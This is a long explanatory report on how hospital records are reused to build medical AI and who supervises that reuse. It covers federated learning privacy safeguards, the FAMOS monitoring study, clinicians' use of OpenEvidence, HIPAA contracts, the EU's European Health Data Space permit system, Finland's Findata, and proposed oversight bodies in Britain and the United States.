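Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who intercepts a hospital's updates might be able to reconstruct the training images. A simple example shows why. Suppose a hospital trains a standard risk model (logistic regression) on one patient, with a creatinine of 3.2 and a heart rate of 110. The model gives her a 50% risk of kidney injury, which she didn't have, so its error is 0.5. Training changes each parameter in proportion to the error times the patient's value for that input, so the changes are proportional to 1.6 for creatinine and 55 for heart rate. The model also has a constant term, whose input is always 1, so its change is proportional to 0.5. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first two changes by the third to recover 3.2 and 110.

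With thousands of patients and several steps of training, the patients' values mix and this simple division no longer works. Reconstruction is then much harder, though not always impossible. The risk is greatest for small hospitals and rare diseases.

One remedy is secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator learn the total without seeing any hospital's own contribution. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One of them adds it to its contribution, and the other subtracts it:

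| Hospital | True contribution | Random numbers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,800 | +700, +2,100 | 7,600 |
| B | 1,500 | −700, +350 | 1,150 |
| C | 200 | −2,100, −350 | −2,250 |
| Total | 6,500 | 0 | 6,500 |

The coordinator still gets 6,500 and divides it by 10,000, but the individual messages tell it nothing useful.

This needs extra communication and a way to recover when a hospital drops out, since its random numbers would no longer cancel. It also works poorly in very small federations. With only two hospitals, either one can subtract its own contribution from the total and learn the other's. The bigger problem for a supervisor is that the coordinator can no longer spot a faulty update. If Hospital A had trained on sideways X-rays, its contribution would look as random as every other hospital's.

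Secure aggregation also does nothing about what the finished model has memorised. Differential privacy reduces such memorisation by adding random noise during training, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any possible result of the training,

probability with Ruth Adler's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two swapped. (Many versions allow a very small chance of exceeding this limit.) A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 0.1, including Adler's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which guarantees very little, although the actual leak may be much smaller.

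The noise reduces accuracy most for small hospitals, which also gain the most from federation. If each hospital adds its own noise, the average from a hospital with 100 patients needs about 100 times as much noise as the average from one with 10,000. Combining the two remedies helps, because each hospital can then add a small amount of noise, which is too little on its own but enough once the coordinator adds up the contributions.

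Dayan and colleagues also tried sending only part of each update, and EXAM performed about as well when the institutes shared just 25% of the changes. Sharing less gives an eavesdropper less information, but on its own it doesn't provide a guarantee like the one above.

Someone has to choose ε, the limit on privacy loss in differential privacy, and a developer who wants an accurate model has a reason to set it high. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a 2026 review of 22 studies, found that only 11 clearly described any privacy or security measures and that eight relied mainly on simulated federations.

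### Watching two X-ray tools without collecting the X-rays

Hospitals can use the same approach to monitor a tool after they install it. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested this with two commercial tools that read chest X-rays. They ran both tools on old, de-identified X-rays at two NHS trusts, 898 at one and 564 at the other, to simulate routine use. The images stayed at each trust, and only aggregated results went to a shared dashboard.

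FAMOS tracks whether the X-rays look unusual, whether a tool starts reporting a finding more or less often, and whether staff agreement with the tool changes over time. To track how often the tool reports each finding, it keeps a running score for that finding. Suppose a patient's age and sex suggest a 10% chance that the tool will report an enlarged heart. The software adds about 0.60 to the score if the tool reports one and subtracts about 0.10 if it doesn't. While the tool behaves as expected, the score stays low. If the odds of a report double, the score tends to climb until it crosses a limit and triggers an alert.

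At the first trust, FAMOS flagged 78 X-rays as unusual. The researchers had set the threshold to flag a little under a tenth of the images, so the count means little. About 90% of the flagged images had real quality issues, such as a badly positioned patient. Both tools were stable for most findings, with three alerts for one tool and one for the other. Some of these alerts may be false, because each score had about a 5% chance of a false alert and the researchers tracked many scores at once.

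Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected a tool's results on 180 X-rays, spread over ten sessions in three months. At the first trust, agreement with the tool started at 72% and didn't rise. At the second, the researchers' model implies a rise from about 70% to just over 80%. The readers there were more junior and did the work alongside their clinical duties, so they may have started to rely on the tool too much. Or they may have learned when to trust it. Nobody established which results were correct, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

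The rest of the system has the same gap. A tool that missed a third of lung tumours every month would look stable. FAMOS can alert a hospital when it should investigate, but the hospital still needs people to reread the X-rays.

The researchers also lost the second trust's monitoring data on images and tool outputs, because the system deleted its raw data after 30 days and they tried to extract it too late. Deleting data quickly protects patients, but an investigator who arrived two months after an incident would have had no raw data to examine. The system is also not fully independent, because it belongs to Newton's Tree, a company that sells software for running AI tools in hospitals and employs at least one of the researchers.

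### One physician and more than 100 records

A hospital can control which tools it installs, but doctors can open others in a web browser. One such tool is OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and answers clinical questions. Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked it in 2026 after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). Monument's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections to the block.

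Doctors get better answers from the tool when they describe the patient in detail, and it is extremely popular. ICT&health cites a study in the medical journal JAMA that counted 271 million queries from 952,008 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. The study didn't establish whether the answers were accurate or helped patients.

No data access committee or output check would have caught this. The physician was presumably allowed to read the records, and was using them for patient care, which isn't secondary use. It could become secondary use if the company kept the details and used them for something else. Whether the company may do that depends mainly on the contract.

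### What the contract allows

Under HIPAA, a hospital that gives identifiable records to a contractor needs a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what the contractor may do with them. The contractor can use the records to provide its service. If the agreement allows, it can also use them for its own management or de-identify them. HIPAA does not cover the de-identified records, so the contractor can train its next model on them unless the contract forbids it.

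A doctor can't solve the problem by personally accepting a company's agreement. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* warns staff that such individual agreements don't cover the hospital group's data. ("PHI" is protected health information.) MaineHealth had tried to negotiate its own agreement with OpenEvidence but had not reached acceptable terms.

Cedars-Sinai, which is connecting OpenEvidence to its patient records, says the company will use patient information only to support individual patients' care and won't store it. Mount Sinai in New York chose a narrower arrangement, in which doctors can open OpenEvidence from a patient's record but the company gets no access to the data, according to a news story reposted in Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). These are the hospitals' own descriptions, and patients can't normally read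 the contracts to check them.

In December 2026 OpenEvidence began offering such arrangements to every American health system. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the offer includes an institution-wide agreement and has no licence or integration fees. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) suggests that the price could set the company apart in a very competitive market. The offer also gives hospitals a safer alternative to a ban that doctors may try to get around. But a free connection to the record system could carry far more patient data than doctors typed in by hand, which makes the limits on storage and reuse more important.

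Contracts that protect patient records may still leave the company free to use data about the doctors. According to HLTH (2026), OpenEvidence and Boston Children's Hospital plan to study how use of the tool relates to clinical practice, with aggregated data on clinicians and no patient data. This seems fairly harmless, but the questions doctors type into the tool would be more sensitive, because "61-year-old woman, pneumonia, kidneys failing on day three" describes Adler quite well without naming her.

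Patients who upload their own records have less protection than the hospital's contract would give them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group unrelated to the software company Epic, warns that HIPAA doesn't cover records that people share with ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. An article reposted as EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) points out that the data is instead governed by OpenAI's terms of service, which the company can change at any time. The Federal Trade Commission can still act if a company breaks its promises to users, but it doesn't control in advance what the company promises.

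## How do Europe's health data access bodies decide who may use records?

Epic, the Foresight consortium and UK Biobank all helped decide who could use records that they wanted used. The European Union is giving that decision to public authorities. Under its European Health Data Space (EHDS) Regulation (2025/327), each member country must have at least one health data access body. From 26 March 2029, hospitals will have to supply records when this body asks, and anyone who wants to use them through the new system will need a data permit. The body can also inspect what users take out, withdraw permits and impose fines. No British or American supervisor has all of these powers over hospital records.

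Health data access bodies will check each application against the conditions listed in the regulation. These conditions cover the project's purpose, but they include an ethics review only where national law requires one.

### Which records, and for which purposes?

Article 51 lists 17 categories of data, including patient records, insurance claims, disease registries, genetic data, and data from clinical trials and wellness apps. The public and private organisations that must supply this data include hospitals, care homes, research institutes and companies that develop health products. Individuals and businesses with fewer than ten staff and little turnover are exempt unless a country decides otherwise, so some doctors' practices may not have to supply data.

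Article 53 lists the permitted purposes. Only public bodies, or organisations working for them, may use the data for public-interest work in public health, for policymaking or for official statistics. Anyone may apply to use data for teaching, for improving care, or for scientific research that aims to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. Research includes developing products and the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms".

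One of the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, states that privately funded work also counts as research. It also states that research should lead to products at "affordable and fair prices", but price isn't among the conditions for a permit.

Article 54 forbids some uses outright:

- decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data
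- decisions about job offers, or worse terms for insurance and loans
- advertising and marketing
- developing harmful products, such as tobacco, alcoholic drinks and weapons
- activities that conflict with ethical provisions in national law

According to recital 62, the last ban doesn't cover national ethics rules about consent, because EU law overrides them. A country therefore couldn't block a permit by arguing that its ethics rules require each patient's consent, but it may add stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps.

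A developer may not need a permit if a hospital is willing to deal with it directly. Juuti, Amorim and colleagues (2026) write in *Guideline for health data access bodies on the procedures and formats* that the regulation doesn't hinder or replace existing mechanisms or contracts. A hospital can still sign its own agreement with a company if the GDPR and national law allow it, and the health data access body would normally have no role in the decision. The guideline comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national health authorities are preparing for the new system.

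### One company and hospitals in three countries

Suppose a company in Dublin wants CT scans from hospitals in Finland, France and Spain to train a model that finds kidney tumours. It starts with the EU dataset catalogue, a public index that connects the national catalogues (Articles 77 and 79). Each entry describes where the data come from, what they contain and the conditions for using them. Some entries also carry the EU's quality label, but even datasets with the lowest rating stay available.

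The company then files a single application, which the system forwards to all three countries (Article 67). The company must name everyone who would have access to the scans, explain what it wants to do and who would benefit, and justify how long it needs the data. It must also describe its safeguards against misuse and its legal basis under the GDPR. If it wants pseudonymised scans, perhaps to add later biopsy results for the same patients, it must explain why anonymous ones wouldn't be enough. The application template in Juuti and colleagues' guideline is about 35 pages long.

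(A company based outside the EU can apply only if its country has joined the EU's network or gives European applicants comparable access. An American company could presumably apply through a European subsidiary.)

Each body must publish applications soon after receiving them. English family doctors learned about Foresight only after researchers had trained it. Under the EHDS, doctors could read about a similar project and object before the body decided whether to approve it.

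The guideline recommends that staff first check whether the application is complete and consistent, without judging its legal or scientific merits. The access body then has three months to assess it under Article 68. Staff consider whether the purpose is allowed, whether the applicant needs all the data it requests and has suitable expertise, and whether its safeguards and legal basis are adequate. They also consider risks to national security.

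The body must grant the permit if the company meets every condition and refuse it otherwise. Its staff would have no obvious ground for refusing a permit to develop another tumour-finding model just because they thought enough already existed.

Each country's health data access body makes its own decision. It may take the other bodies' decisions into account, or recognise a permit that another body has issued, but it doesn't have to. If a company applied in France, Finland and Spain, France could refuse while the other two agreed, leaving the company with a less varied set of scans.

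Countries can also designate trusted data holders, such as a large hospital with its own secure processing environment. If the company wanted scans only from that hospital, the hospital would have two months to assess the application and recommend a decision. The body would then have another two months to decide, and wouldn't have to follow the recommendation. This "simplified procedure" can take a month longer than the ordinary one, so its main benefit is to save the body's staff some work.

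The permit describes the data and the purpose in detail and names the people who may have access. A consortium would find it harder under this system to approve new projects through one broad agreement, as Foresight's did. The body must publish its decision and its reasons within 30 working days, even if it refuses the permit.

After issuing the permit, the body requests the scans from the hospitals. Either the hospitals or the body can replace patients' names with codes, but only the body or a trusted third party may keep the key that links the codes to the patients.

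| Step | Time limit | Possible extension | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company completes an incomplete application | 4 weeks | None | 68(4) |
| Body decides | 3 months | 3 months | 68(4) |
| Hospital supplies the data | 3 months | 3 months | 60(2) |
| Body makes the data available | 2 months | The body can set a longer period | 68(7) |
| Permit expires | At most 10 years | Once, by up to 10 years | 68(12) |
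| Data in the environment are deleted | 6 months after expiry | None | 68(12) |
| Company publishes its results | 18 months after it finishes | In justified cases | 61(4) |

If everyone used the full time allowed, the company would wait eight months from a complete application to its first scan. With both three-month extensions, it would wait 14 months, or longer if the body needed more time to prepare the data. It would also have to wait for the slowest of the three countries before training on all the scans.

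### From the secure environment to a finished product

The company can work on the scans only in a secure processing environment (Article 73), which must limit access to the people named in the permit and log what they do. Before the company downloads anything, the body must check that it contains no personal data. UK Biobank ran its platform without such a check.

The three countries may each keep their scans in their own environment. The company would then have to train its model through federated learning, if the environments support it. Alternatively, two or more countries can ask the European Commission to provide a shared environment for their data.

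Getting the finished model out could be the hardest step. The regulation allows only non-personal data to leave and has no specific test for trained models, so the staff checking the download would need to decide whether the tumour model had memorised anything about individual patients. They would probably use the European Data Protection Board's case-by-case approach. If they concluded that it had, the company couldn't sell the model.

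The work might also reveal something a patient needs to know. Suppose Ruth Adler were French, and the model found a tumour that her radiologist had missed on an old scan. Article 61 would require the company to report such a significant finding to the health data access body. The company wouldn't know whose scan it was, but the body could use the code to alert Adler's hospital, which would then tell her or her doctor under the conditions in French law. Patients can ask not to be told about such findings.

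The company also has to publish its results within 18 months of finishing its work on the data. The regulation doesn't specify whether it must publish the model itself or only a report on how well the model works. A company would presumably prefer to publish only the report.

Article 64 sets two levels of fines. A company that processes data in breach of its permit, or fails to cooperate with the body, can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% if the company uses the data for a forbidden purpose, takes personal data out of the environment or tries to identify patients. The body can also withdraw the permit and exclude the company from the system for up to five years.

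Neither list of fines covers failure to publish results. The health data access body could still exclude a company that kept its results secret, and a country could add its own penalty. Hospitals face daily fines if they miss the deadline for supplying data or withhold data to obstruct a project.

Anyone whose rights or interests have suffered can complain to a health data access body, and a non-profit organisation can do this on a patient's behalf. The complaint would often go to the same body that issued the permit. Patients can also go to court, and anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the rules has a right to compensation.

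### Who reviews the ethics?

An ethics committee might never consider the tumour model. Under Article 67(2)(j), the company's application must include information about an ethics assessment "where applicable", meaning where national law requires one. That assessment can replace the company's own. Weishäupl, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising ethics in the EHDS*, read this as requiring every application to address ethics. But the regulation doesn't specify what a company's own assessment has to contain, and the EU has no common procedure for reviewing it.

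The company might therefore get three different kinds of review. In France, an ethical and scientific committee that includes patient representatives examines requests for data from the national health data system. Spain's research ethics committees are experienced, but a Spanish patients' group says the country hasn't necessarily built equivalent procedures into the new system. A third country could let the company assess the ethics of its own project.

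This matters most for harms that have little to do with privacy. The American algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs might well have met the conditions for a permit. It was meant to improve care, and its developers could have had good safeguards and a good reason to need the data. A health data access body might have stopped it under the ban on decisions that harm a group, but only if someone had noticed the problem in advance. An ethics committee with the right expertise would have been more likely to notice it.

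Weishäupl and colleagues work for national health institutions in Austria, Belgium and Denmark. They drew their proposals from a TEHDAS2 workshop with officials, ethics committee members, researchers and patients' representatives:

- minimum standards that every ethics assessment should consider, such as fairness and the effect on vulnerable groups, with closer review for riskier projects
- a voluntary EU reference framework with standard forms, guiding questions and worked examples, including examples of training algorithms
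- agreements under which one country can rely on another's ethics assessment
- a public EU register of approved projects, modelled on the one for clinical trials, with the ethical reasons for each approval
- training and shared expertise for the people who assess applications

They also suggest data solidarity as a possible basis for the questions. Under this approach, reviewers would ask whether a project creates public value, how it prevents harm, and whether communities share in the commercial benefits. For the tumour model, reviewers might ask whether the hospitals that supplied scans would pay less for it. The permit conditions don't cover such a discount.

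The agreements between countries would probably help the company most, because three committees might otherwise ask it the same questions. But a careless approval in one country would also count in the others, so Weishäupl and colleagues would make the agreements conditional on comparable standards and safeguards.

None of these tools would oblige a country to have an ethics review. Weishäupl and colleagues consider a single EU procedure neither proportionate nor feasible, because ethics review is so closely tied to national law. They point to the EU's clinical trial rules, which created one application portal but left ethics review to each country. Ethics committees have gradually become more consistent under those rules, but only through continuous effort. A country with no independent reviewers could adopt every standard form and still lack independent review.

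### What patients' organisations want

*European Health Data Space implementation*, a June 2026 paper by the European Patients' Forum, an umbrella group of 82 organisations, raises three concerns about how health data access bodies will issue permits.

The regulation gives examples of the "public interest" but doesn't define it. The Forum's Spanish member warns that very different projects could all claim to serve the public interest without showing much benefit to patients. The Forum wants an EU definition with practical criteria and examples.

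A definition of public interest would help, but it might not affect companies much. The regulation reserves the public-interest purpose for public bodies, so the Dublin company would apply under scientific research instead. The more important question for its application is how much evidence of benefit to patients an access body should demand. The Forum's German member makes a similar complaint, that Germany gives access to applicants who can show a "scientific interest".

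The Forum's second concern is that patients may have no real part in running the bodies. The regulation requires the bodies to cooperate with patients' representatives but doesn't give patients a seat or a vote. In the Netherlands, patients' representatives chair an advisory board for the project that is setting up the national body, but they don't know whether they will have a role once it opens. Forum members in the Czech Republic and Sweden say consultation is often ad hoc. The Forum wants every body to have a patient and public advisory board with a clear mandate and paid members. Paying them seems reasonable, since few volunteers could keep up with 35-page applications about machine learning.

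The third concern is that pressure to issue permits quickly will weaken ethical and scientific review, especially in countries that now review projects thoroughly. France's patients' federation argues that "independent evaluation should not serve as an adjustment variable" when governments simplify access.

Under the regulation, a health data access body has three to six months to decide on an application, and applicants don't automatically get a permit if the body misses the deadline. The limit of 30 working days that the Forum cites applies to publishing a decision already made, so the deadlines may be less of a threat than the Forum suggests. Staff shortages could be a bigger problem, particularly in small countries that receive many complicated applications.

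Supporters of faster access can point out that delay also harms patients. A model for a rare kidney cancer may need scans from many countries, and each additional review postpones any benefit. Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health says on its *EHDS Regulation* page that it expects common rules to support international research and perhaps speed up permits. *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, from the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, presents the system as a foundation for European leadership in health data and AI. These are good reasons for common rules and a single application, but they don't show that any particular ethics review is unnecessary.

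### How well has Finland's permit authority worked?

Finland has had a similar body, Findata, since 2019. It issues permits for research and other secondary uses of health and social data, and researchers analyse the records in secure environments. Findata has the same time limit as the EU's, and says it decides within three months of receiving all the information it needs, with up to three more in exceptionally difficult cases.

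TEHDAS's *Finland country visit factsheet* (2023) reports earlier waits of up to 14 months at Findata, Finland's health data permit authority. By the time of the visit, Findata was checking applications within a week and deciding in three to four months on average. Getting data directly from a single hospital or registry took about two to three months.

In 2024 Findata received 316 applications and made 340 decisions, with a median time of 82 days, according to Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025). (Quantify is a research company and a regular Findata customer, and its figures come from Findata's annual review.)

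| Decisions in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| New permits granted | 114 |
| Changes to existing permits | 183 |
| Requests for statistics only | 22 |
| Other decisions | 21 |
| Total | 340 |

The median is within the three-month limit, but it seems to cover all decisions, more than half of which were changes to existing permits. Changes are presumably simpler, so new permits may well have taken longer. The figure also excludes the time needed to deliver the data after a decision.

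Findata seems to refuse few applications. Even if all 21 of the other decisions were refusals of new permits, it would have approved 84% of the new permit applications it decided. This could be because staff get applicants to fix problems before a decision, or because the conditions are easy to meet. The numbers don't show which explanation is right or whether Findata ever stopped a harmful project.

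Finland changed the law that governs Findata because several stakeholder groups complained that it was hard to apply and that it was unclear how it fitted with other rules, according to *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, an account by the Finnish law firm Dittmar & Indrenius. The reform covers permits, anonymisation, costs and international cooperation, among other subjects.

One of the changes makes Findata partly optional. Applicants who want data from several organisations used to have to go through it, but since 2026 they have been able to apply to each organisation separately, as the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data* page explains. Other organisations will also be able to combine datasets. This should help researchers stuck in a queue, but no single authority will necessarily see a whole project, and an applicant who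 expects a difficult review can try another route.

The EU's bodies will have to publish more about their performance. Every two years each country must report how many permits its bodies refused, what fines they imposed, and the average time between an application and access to the data (Article 59). The report must also give the number of AI applications and other digital products that developers built with the data, but it doesn't have to give the number of complaints.

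### Preparing for 2029

The system will open in stages, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026) from DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their bodies and for the Commission to adopt most of the technical rules |
| 26 March 2029 | Applications open for most data, including patient records |
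| 26 March 2031 | Genetic and molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts and data on social factors become available |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network |

The Dublin company could apply for scans in 2029, but if it also wanted the genetic sequences of the patients' tumours, it would have to wait until 2031.

Countries are at very different stages of setting up these bodies. Finland already has Findata, and the Forum's German member describes a body in Germany that gives researchers access. The Netherlands is still building its body. Ireland has passed a first law, the Health Information Act, and plans more, according to *Data and Digital*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The Czech Republic has postponed its detailed rules on secondary use until it gets more guidance from the EU. A Czech patients' group worries that this also delays decisions about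 safeguards and patients' oversight.

Much of that guidance is still in draft. By April 2026, the Commission had published draft rules on how holders must describe their datasets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). In September it consulted on draft rules for the network that will connect the national bodies. Europalov's Norwegian summary, *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU*, notes that the draft includes a system for sharing information about enforcement. This should make it harder for a company that loses its permit in Spain to get one in Finland without the Finnish body knowing.

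The standard application and permit forms are due for a vote in December 2026, according to *EHDS Espresso Art 70 mallipohjat*, a Finnish presentation (Juuti, 2026). Juuti works at Findata and is the lead author of the TEHDAS2 guideline, so Finnish experience is likely to influence how the other countries work. The guideline isn't binding and leaves countries free to design their own procedures within the regulation.

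An EHDS Board of national representatives is meant to keep the bodies consistent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026) sets out its rules. A Commission official and an elected national representative chair the Board together. It tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority of the countries present, with one vote per country and none for the Commission. It must publish its agendas and minutes, except where disclosure would harm a protected interest.

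The Board can issue non-binding guidelines, but it can't overturn a permit. If Spain approved projects that France would reject, the Board could discuss the difference and recommend a common approach. Patients' organisations don't have seats on the Board, but they will belong to a separate stakeholder forum with industry and researchers.

The bodies will also have to start enforcing the rules before they have full EU guidance on how to do so. The Commission's deadline for guidelines on penalties is 26 March 2032, three years after the first companies can apply.

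## What independent supervisors have been proposed, and would they work?

Most other proposals for supervising the reuse of hospital records have much less legal force than the EU's health data access bodies. Some would give new duties to existing committees, while others would set up a new agency. One British bill would instead move national patient data from a separate public body into a minister's own department.

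The failures of the last few years suggest five questions to ask about any supervisor:

1. Who appoints it? UK Biobank's board chose all five members of the committee that investigated UK Biobank, and three of them were its own trustees.
2. What does it review? The ethics boards behind GlucoSurvAI seem to have considered only whether the data identified anyone.
3. Do its decisions bind? NHS England can approve a project that the Advisory Group for Data has advised against.
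4. Does it act after access is granted? UK Biobank vetted its researchers carefully, but the data went on sale after they had access.
5. Who can appeal? Researchers may want to challenge a refusal, and patients or doctors may want to challenge an approval.

Even with good answers to all five questions, a supervisor may make bad decisions. An outsider has less reason to want a project to go ahead, but may also know too little about hospital coding to notice the project's flaws.

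### Ethical review by data access committees

McKay and colleagues distinguish between upstream and downstream problems. Upstream problems affect the people whose records researchers use, mainly through loss of privacy, and existing safeguards deal with these fairly well. Downstream problems affect whole groups once somebody puts the research to use. For example, the American algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs could have harmed patients whose records were never in its training data.

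Ethics committees often don't see projects that reuse hospital records for medical AI, and McKay and colleagues aren't sure that reform will come. Data access committees already receive requests for the records and tend to know more about data sharing than ethics committees. Many also make ethical judgements informally, for example by restricting or flagging culturally or politically controversial uses. McKay and colleagues therefore expect that making this a formal duty would be easier than setting up new panels everywhere.

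McKay and colleagues would count a review as ethical review only if the reviewers have ethical expertise and no conflict of interest in the research. They want committees of data managers and scientists, which may not meet this standard, to add independent professionals, such as bioethicists, legal scholars and social scientists, as well as lay members.

The case for lay members is partly about fairness, since a committee that shares data for the public's benefit has to decide what counts as a benefit, and the public should have a say. Lay members may also notice harms that experts miss. For example, a patient who had struggled to afford a doctor might have asked why the American algorithm treated low spending as a sign of low need. McKay and colleagues accept that few members of the public know much about medical AI and that no committee can represent every group.

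A database's own committee also has an interest in seeing the data used. The operator needs users to justify the cost of the database, and Cheah and Piasecki want these committees to promote sharing. McKay and colleagues discuss the conflict of interest mainly for small research groups, where the scientist who runs the project may also approve requests. They suggest that funders could support a central committee for such groups, or that applicants could provide evidence of an independent ethical review.

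Large organisations seem to have the same problem. In the case of Foresight, the consortium that wanted the research also ran the board that seems to have approved it. Requiring independent review would therefore be a sensible safeguard for large databases too, although it would bring back some of the delay that the exemption from ethics review avoids.

UK Biobank comes closer to what McKay and colleagues describe, but its ethicists and its panel of participants only advise. A data access committee controls the data, so its decision normally binds the applicant. It therefore matters a great deal whether the committee's ethicists and lay members can vote or only comment. McKay and colleagues concentrate on applications, so each database would have to decide how to monitor users afterwards and whether anyone could appeal.

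The proposal is weakest when the developer already holds the records. Epic may not have needed anyone's permission to train Curiosity on Cosmos, so a committee that waits for applications might never have seen the project. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review board, which considers the later effects of research, isn't tied to a database. A similar board could examine a university's work on its own hospital's records, but it would have no authority over a company like Epic.

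### An impact assessment before access

NHS England has tried giving part of the supervision to the applicants. It worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, to design an algorithmic impact assessment. Developers use the assessment to consider how an AI system might affect society before anyone uses the system.

NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI* describes a trial of the assessment for national collections of medical images, such as the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. Before getting any images, developers would discuss the risks and benefits of their idea with patients and the public.

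The timing is the best part of this plan. A developer who learns at this stage that a chest X-ray tool may work badly for young patients can still look for more of their X-rays or change what the tool predicts. Either change would cost much more after two years of work, and the developer would be more tempted to leave the tool as it is.

But the developer carries out the assessment and has a reason to play down any problems. The assessment will restrain a careless developer only if the people who control the images read it critically and are willing to refuse access. It is therefore more useful as evidence for a supervisor than as a replacement for one.

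NHS England hoped the trial would show the value of involving patients early. Its page now lists the AI programme behind the trial as completed but gives no results, so it is unclear whether the assessment changed any project.

NHS England also arranged a public dialogue on how it should grant access to data for AI. The group overseeing it included people from medConfidential, the BMA, HDR UK and the ICO, all of which were later involved in the dispute over Foresight. So people who ran national data projects and people who criticised them had already discussed these questions together, but nobody made the answers binding.

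### A public repository of AI training data in the United States

The US health department paid for a more detailed design. *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single public repository could hold de-identified datasets from many institutions. The team works at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and in the department's planning and evaluation office.

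The framework, published in July 2026, is not official policy. It includes a notice that the authors alone are responsible for its contents and that readers should not treat any statement in it as the department's position.

Ryan and colleagues divide the work among four groups:

| Group | Main job |
|---|---|
| Governance committee | Oversees the rules on access and may review requests for higher-risk data |
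| Data stewards | Check that datasets meet standards for quality, documentation and privacy, and that users follow the rules |
| Data custodians | Run the technical systems, keep them secure and monitor controlled access |
| User support staff | Help users get started and answer their questions |

The committee would include AI researchers, clinicians, and patients or other data contributors. It would publish its decisions, and the repository could publish regular summaries of approved projects and compliance reviews. This would make the repository much more open than Cosmos.

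Access would depend on risk. Tier 1 would be open to users who want de-identified, low-risk data. Tier 2 would cover de-identified data that are still sensitive, such as records of rare diseases or vulnerable groups, or notes whose wording could reveal the place or hospital. Tier 2 users would have to sign an agreement stating their purpose, how long they may keep the data and what they must report if they find a privacy problem. Ryan and colleagues also want all users to complete training in ethics and responsible data use.

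The framework requires unusually thorough documentation. Each dataset would need a record of how the institution removed identifying details and a formal statistical estimate of the risk that someone could still identify a patient. HIPAA's Safe Harbor route requires no such estimate. The estimate is especially worthwhile because the framework is aimed particularly at language-processing tools, and clinical notes can contain sensitive remarks that remain after software has removed the names.

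Institutions would also have to explain in detail how they obtained patients' consent and authorisation, including how they told patients that their records would be used to train AI. This could be the framework's most awkward requirement, because American hospitals don't need consent to share de-identified records, and many have never asked for it. If a hospital could comply by stating that it had no consent, the rule would make sharing without consent more visible but wouldn't change it. Otherwise, the repository might have to reject much of the data it was designed to hold. Ryan and colleagues don't explain which they intend.

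The repository would undergo a governance audit at least once a year. Auditors would check whether its policies still fit the law and look at access logs, rule violations, appeals and user feedback. The repository would then publish a report on the outcome.

This design does well on transparency and on continuing to supervise users after they get the data. It is less clear about independence, because the framework doesn't specify who would appoint the committee or whether the auditors would come from outside, and it recommends using the host organisation's existing governance arrangements where possible. It lists appeals among the things to audit, but its sections on governance and access don't describe how to make one.

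The repository would also have trouble enforcing its rules. The committee would decide who may download data and how to enforce the limits in the user agreements, but banning a user can't recover data they have already downloaded, as UK Biobank found. The repository would have even less control over Tier 1 data, which anyone can obtain. If researchers later discovered a new way to identify patients in a Tier 1 dataset, moving the dataset to Tier 2 would not affect copies already in circulation.

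### Britain's Health Data Research Service

Britain is already building a new national body, the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), but its main purpose is to make access easier. (It is separate from HDR UK, the charity involved in Foresight.)

The idea for the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) came from the Sudlow review of 2024, which recommended a national health data service with accountable senior leaders. According to the House of Lords Library, the government announced HDRS in April 2025 with £500 million of public money and £100 million from Wellcome, a research charity. Approved researchers would access linked GP, hospital, prescribing and death records from across the country through a single route. HDRS is also meant to provide scans, laboratory results and genetic data, support clinical trials, and standardise agreements and approvals.

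OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) describes HDRS as a UK-wide, government-owned company. Green Park's recruitment page, *Health Data Research Service (HDRS)*, describes it as "directly accountable to Ministers". Its chief executive is Melanie Ivarsson. Its chair, Baroness Blackwood, also chairs Oxford University Innovation and, until the end of 2026, Genomics England, and sits on the boards of biotechnology organisations. Those connections are useful for setting up a research service, but they would be less reassuring in someone who had to refuse requests from researchers and companies.

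Sources disagree about whether HDRS has launched. BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) reported in July that HDRS had launched that month. In a briefing for a September debate, the House of Lords Library expected the first parts of the service by the end of the year. On 6 December, HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) still described the service as "being built". BioCentury may have meant that the organisation had started work, not that researchers could already use the full service.

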